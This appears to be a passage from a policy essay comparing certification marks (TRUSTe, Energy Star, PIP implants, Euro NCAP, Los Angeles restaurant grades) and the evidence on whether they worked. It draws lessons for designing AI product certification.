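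Researchers can test an old version of an AI app if the developer kept a copy and the underlying model still runs, whereas they can't go back and measure a factory's smoke from five years ago. Certifiers could require applicants to store the version of their app they had on the day they first applied.

None of this would remove the problem of unrecorded motivation. A certifier with more applicants than it can assess could remove most of it by drawing lots to decide who goes first. Researchers could then compare companies assessed this year with those still waiting, since all of them wanted the mark and only chance decided the order. Companies still waiting might start improving early, which would make certification look less effective than it is, so the researchers would need to test every app before the draw.

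## What product and online marks did to safety and honesty

Millions of people have seen a privacy seal on a website or the Energy Star label on a refrigerator, while hardly any shopper sees a factory's safety certificate. Product and online marks should also be easier to study, because an outsider can visit the website or buy the refrigerator and check. A researcher who checked websites for the best-known privacy seal found that those with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

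### The privacy seal that attracted untrustworthy sites

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a US nonprofit that certified websites' privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on site owners' own descriptions of their sites and on complaints from users. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

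To assess whether sites deserved the seal, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. Signing up at one site on TRUSTe's list led to 485 emails a week. The software also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and checked the site for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

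Edelman compared about half a million of the most visited websites.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members still did worse after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether it was a .com or a .org. They also did worse when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

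A weak test alone can't produce this result. If TRUSTe had handed out seals at random, sites with and without them would have been about equally trustworthy. Instead, 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. If TRUSTe passed 90% of trustworthy applicants and 60% of untrustworthy ones, for example, untrustworthy sites must have applied at more than three times the rate of trustworthy ones. They may well have had more to gain, since a site that people already trust doesn't need a seal. So a mark can be a bad sign even if its test is somewhat informative. The earlier examples left out this possibility by assuming that safe products always apply.

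TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It also said one of the four sites Edelman had named was on its member list by mistake and had never displayed the seal. The first objection has some merit, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still send a lot of junk mail. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But if the two organisations were measuring different things, TRUSTe's members should have looked about average, and they looked worse.

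TRUSTe added that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. If so, the seal may have improved some sites' privacy practices even while it attracted worse sites. Edelman compared sites at a single point in time, so his results can't rule this out.

Members seem to have become less trustworthy as the membership grew. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% because these counts include less popular sites. Edelman had no measurements from the early years, so he assumed that sites behaved then as they did later. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit because users were slow to notice the change. The same could happen to an AI mark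 that launches with famous companies.

### What the stricter seal did differently

BBBOnLine was a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, a US network of nonprofits that handles complaints about companies. A site had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Its members did much better than TRUSTe's, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

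BBBOnLine's stricter checks probably kept bad sites out, but there is only weak evidence that the sites it certified were better than ordinary ones. At the average rate, about seven of the 287 certified sites would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but not statistically significant.

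Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so the fees alone can't explain why TRUSTe did so badly. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Edelman thinks the programme closed because so few sites had joined.

### A thousand missed reviews

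TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC's legal notice, *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), instead gives the number as almost 1,000 companies and dates the failures from June 1997.

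TRUSTe's chief executive replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014). Most of the affected clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe reviewed them when they renewed. That makes the failure smaller, but a website can change a lot in the two years between reviews.

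Some of the reviews that did take place were lenient. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, yet for five years it recertified some sites whose privacy policies still called it a nonprofit. It asked them to correct the statement but didn't insist.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or about $200 per missed review, which is little compared with fees of up to $7,999 a year. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $16,000, which is a much stronger deterrent.

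The clients knew about the missed reviews but had little reason to report them, because a skipped review saved them work. Users could not easily tell, since they saw the same seal whether or not a review had happened. A register showing the date of each company's latest review would have made the gaps obvious.

The company, now called TrustArc, sells an AI certification that comes with the TRUSTe seal. The certification launched in March 2024, according to MediaNews4U. TrustArc again promises an annual review. The old case is not evidence that it is missing reviews now, but a buyer has good reason to ask when the last one took place.

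### Energy Star and the gasoline-powered alarm clock

Energy Star's history shows what can happen when a certifier accepts an applicant's figures without checking them. Until 2011, most manufacturers tested their own products and sent in the results. Because Energy Star certifies energy use rather than safety, its history can't show whether a mark prevents accidents.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested how well Energy Star screened applications for its label. GAO staff set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

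Energy Star approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its energy figures looked plausible, and officials later said that probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star also approved an air cleaner that the fake company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached, and it approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier's figures looked too good, officials asked the company to confirm them and accepted its email as proof.

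Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Of the other 16, Energy Star approved 14, left two unanswered and rejected none. It rejected two of the four. One was a ventilating fan, which failed because officials contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested it and learned that the laboratory had not. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the company's word and never contacted the laboratory. Requiring outside tests therefore helped only when someone confirmed that the tests had happened. A similar investigation would suit any AI mark that relies on a company's own test results.

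GAO chose its products to probe for weaknesses, and its fake companies had no reputation to lose, so its results don't imply that three-quarters of real Energy Star products were frauds. Real manufacturers also test one another's products and report violations. GAO didn't examine how well these checks worked on goods already in shops.

However, the label did influence buyers. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers to place orders because they had seen those manufacturers on Energy Star's website.

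### Outside testing after 2011

Since 2011, products have needed testing by a recognised laboratory and approval by an independent certifier before they can carry the Energy Star label. Certifiers also retest some of the approved models every year. They must pick at least half of these models at random, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). They can choose the rest for reasons such as high sales, an earlier failure or a competitor's request. Manufacturers pay for the retests.

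In 2023 certifiers retested 1,218 models, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). Lighting made up 11% of the tests but 61% of the disqualifications. Some of the disqualified models may have failed in an earlier year, so these figures don't give an exact failure rate for lighting, but buyers of light bulbs still had much more reason for doubt than buyers of computers. A scheme that certifies many kinds of AI product should likewise publish its results by category, because an overall average can hide a problem in one of them.

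No comparable compliance rate exists from before 2011, so nobody can say how much the reform raised compliance. Some models were in the sample because certifiers already suspected them, so the true rate could be higher than 94%. But the organisations that carry out the retests earn fees from certifying products, so they may not be eager to find mistakes. The Department of Energy partly guards against this by paying for additional tests of products it has reason to suspect.

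The new system cost more, and some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that they were considering participating less because of the testing. As a concession, manufacturers could use their own unaccredited laboratories if someone witnessed or supervised the test, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. Similarly, if a developer won't let its model leave its own computers, an AI certifier could bring the questions and watch the test run there.

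Good testing also can't make up for an old standard. The EPA has not updated Energy Star's requirements since early 2025, and the Department of Energy is due to take over the programme by July 2027. As ordinary appliances improve, buyers learn less from a label with unchanged requirements, and an AI standard would go out of date much faster than one for appliances.

### Breast implants and an audit of procedures

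Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. The implants had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, throughout the scandal.

PIP legally needed this certification to sell its implants in the European Union, so the case can't show which companies would volunteer for a mark. It is useful because the certifier mainly audited procedures, as many AI certifiers do. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress'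 *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

The law largely supported that view. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But an auditor who announces each visit and sees only the records the company chooses to show is unlikely to find such evidence.

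Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output might have been enough. In 2021 a French appeal court said that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). If a manufacturer bought enough approved gel for 10,000 implants a year and sold 50,000, an auditor with the invoices and sales figures could find the problem in an afternoon without cutting open an implant.

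An auditor could do the same with the maker of the tutoring app. If the company released 30 versions last year and has test reports for 12, it either didn't test the other 18 or didn't keep the results. Its bills from the language model's provider would show whether the app runs on the model that the certifier tested. These checks are cheap and harder to cheat on than an interview, because the company would have to falsify records that another firm also holds.

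Courts have disagreed for years about who should pay for the failure, and the threat of a lawsuit can't do much to keep a certifier careful if nobody can predict the outcome. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The 2021 ruling went against it and awarded €3,000 to each of the women concerned. TÜV Rheinland says a Paris court dismissed many other claims three months later. In 2023 a group of 13 victims won an average of €16,555 each, Reuters reported. In Germany, every court that ruled on the question before it reached the federal court found the certifier not liable, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

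### Crash ratings that a manufacturer can't refuse

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has rated new cars since 1997, on a scale that now runs from zero to five stars. Manufacturers sponsor many of the tests, but Euro NCAP can also buy a car, crash it and publish the result even if the manufacturer hasn't applied or agreed.

Renault's electric Zoe earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2013. In 2021 Euro NCAP tested a revised version, which had a less protective side airbag, under tougher rules and gave it no stars. The second test might never have happened if it had depended on an application from Renault.

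Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010), in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, checked whether Euro NCAP's star ratings predict injuries on real roads. They studied two-car crashes in Sweden and compared how often people were hurt in each car. Suppose that in 1,000 crashes between a five-star car and another car, both drivers are injured 60 times, only the driver of the five-star car 90 times and only the other driver 140 times. The risk in the five-star car is then (60 + 90) / (60 + 140), or 75% of the risk in the other car. Because the method compares drivers in the same crash, a car can't look safer just because its drivers rarely crash.

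Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68% lower risk of fatal injury. The last figure has a margin of error of 32 percentage points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 36% to 100%.

This is good evidence that the stars give buyers real information about safety. It doesn't show that each extra star caused the reduction, since five-star cars also tend to be newer and may have other improvements that the test doesn't measure. Differences in weight matter too, because the heavier car in a collision usually protects its occupants better but puts the people in the other car at greater risk.

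The study also does not show that Euro NCAP made manufacturers build safer cars. Euro NCAP probably had some influence, since ratings rose quickly after 1997 and many manufacturers advertise their stars. But the European Union introduced stricter compulsory crash tests for new models in 1998, safety technology was improving anyway, and there was no similar market without ratings to compare against.

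AI marks lack even the first kind of evidence. To get it, a certifier would have to show that apps with better test results later cause fewer incidents, which would require the incident records described earlier.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with an A, B or C for hygiene, based on inspections that were already compulsory. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let the owner decide.

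Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grade cards were introduced, including in cities where displaying them was optional. Customers also began to consider hygiene when choosing where to eat. But higher scores aren't proof of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may be tempted to raise a score of 89, which earns a B, to 90, which earns an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

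For years this finding was among the best evidence that publishing a grade can make people safer. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined it with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report, and did not find the fall in illness.

The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before the grades began. If an outbreak raises hospital admissions from 400 a year to 500, the return to normal looks like a 20% improvement. The same method produced a similar "effect" in neighbouring southern California counties that had not changed their grading, so the grades can't explain the drop.

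Despite the reanalysis, the grades may still have improved health. Many people catch food poisoning at home, so even a real improvement in restaurants could be hard to detect in hospital data. Inspection scores did rise, but without evidence that illness fell, it is much harder to tell how much of the rise came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. An AI certifier that reports rising scores on its own test would face the same doubt.

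### The five cases compared

| Case | Who starts the test | Who pays | Checks after approval | Can buyers see a failure? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website | The website | Yearly reviews, some of them missed | Rarely | Popular sites with the seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| Energy Star since 2011 | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Yearly retests, at least half of them random | Yes, on a public list of disqualified models | 94% of retested models complied in 2023 |
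| PIP implants (compulsory) | The manufacturer, to meet the law | The manufacturer | Audits of the quality system | Not until regulators stepped in | The certifier missed the fraud |
| Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP or the manufacturer | Governments, clubs and other members, or the manufacturer | New tests of some revised models | Yes, as a low rating | Serious and fatal injuries 23% less likely with five stars than with two |
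| Los Angeles restaurants | The county | Restaurants, through permit fees | Repeat inspections | Yes, if the card is on display | Higher scores, but a disputed effect on illness |

Whether applicants pay, as listed in the payment column, seems to matter less than what they can do with their money. Restaurants pay for their inspections just as websites paid TRUSTe, but a restaurant can't hire a more lenient inspector or opt out of inspection. Energy Star's manufacturers paid for the retests that disqualified their products.

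The cases with the most visible failures also have the better results, but five cases are too few to establish a rule. The marks also measure very different things, and a refrigerator's energy use is far easier to check than a website's honesty. Good tests may also partly explain the visible failures, since a certifier that rarely finds faults has few to publish.

Most current AI marks resemble TRUSTe more than Euro NCAP, since developers apply and pay for them and refusals usually stay private. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are closer to Energy Star's retests, but the developer still chooses which agent the certifier examines, whereas a carmaker can't limit Euro NCAP's testing to its safest car.
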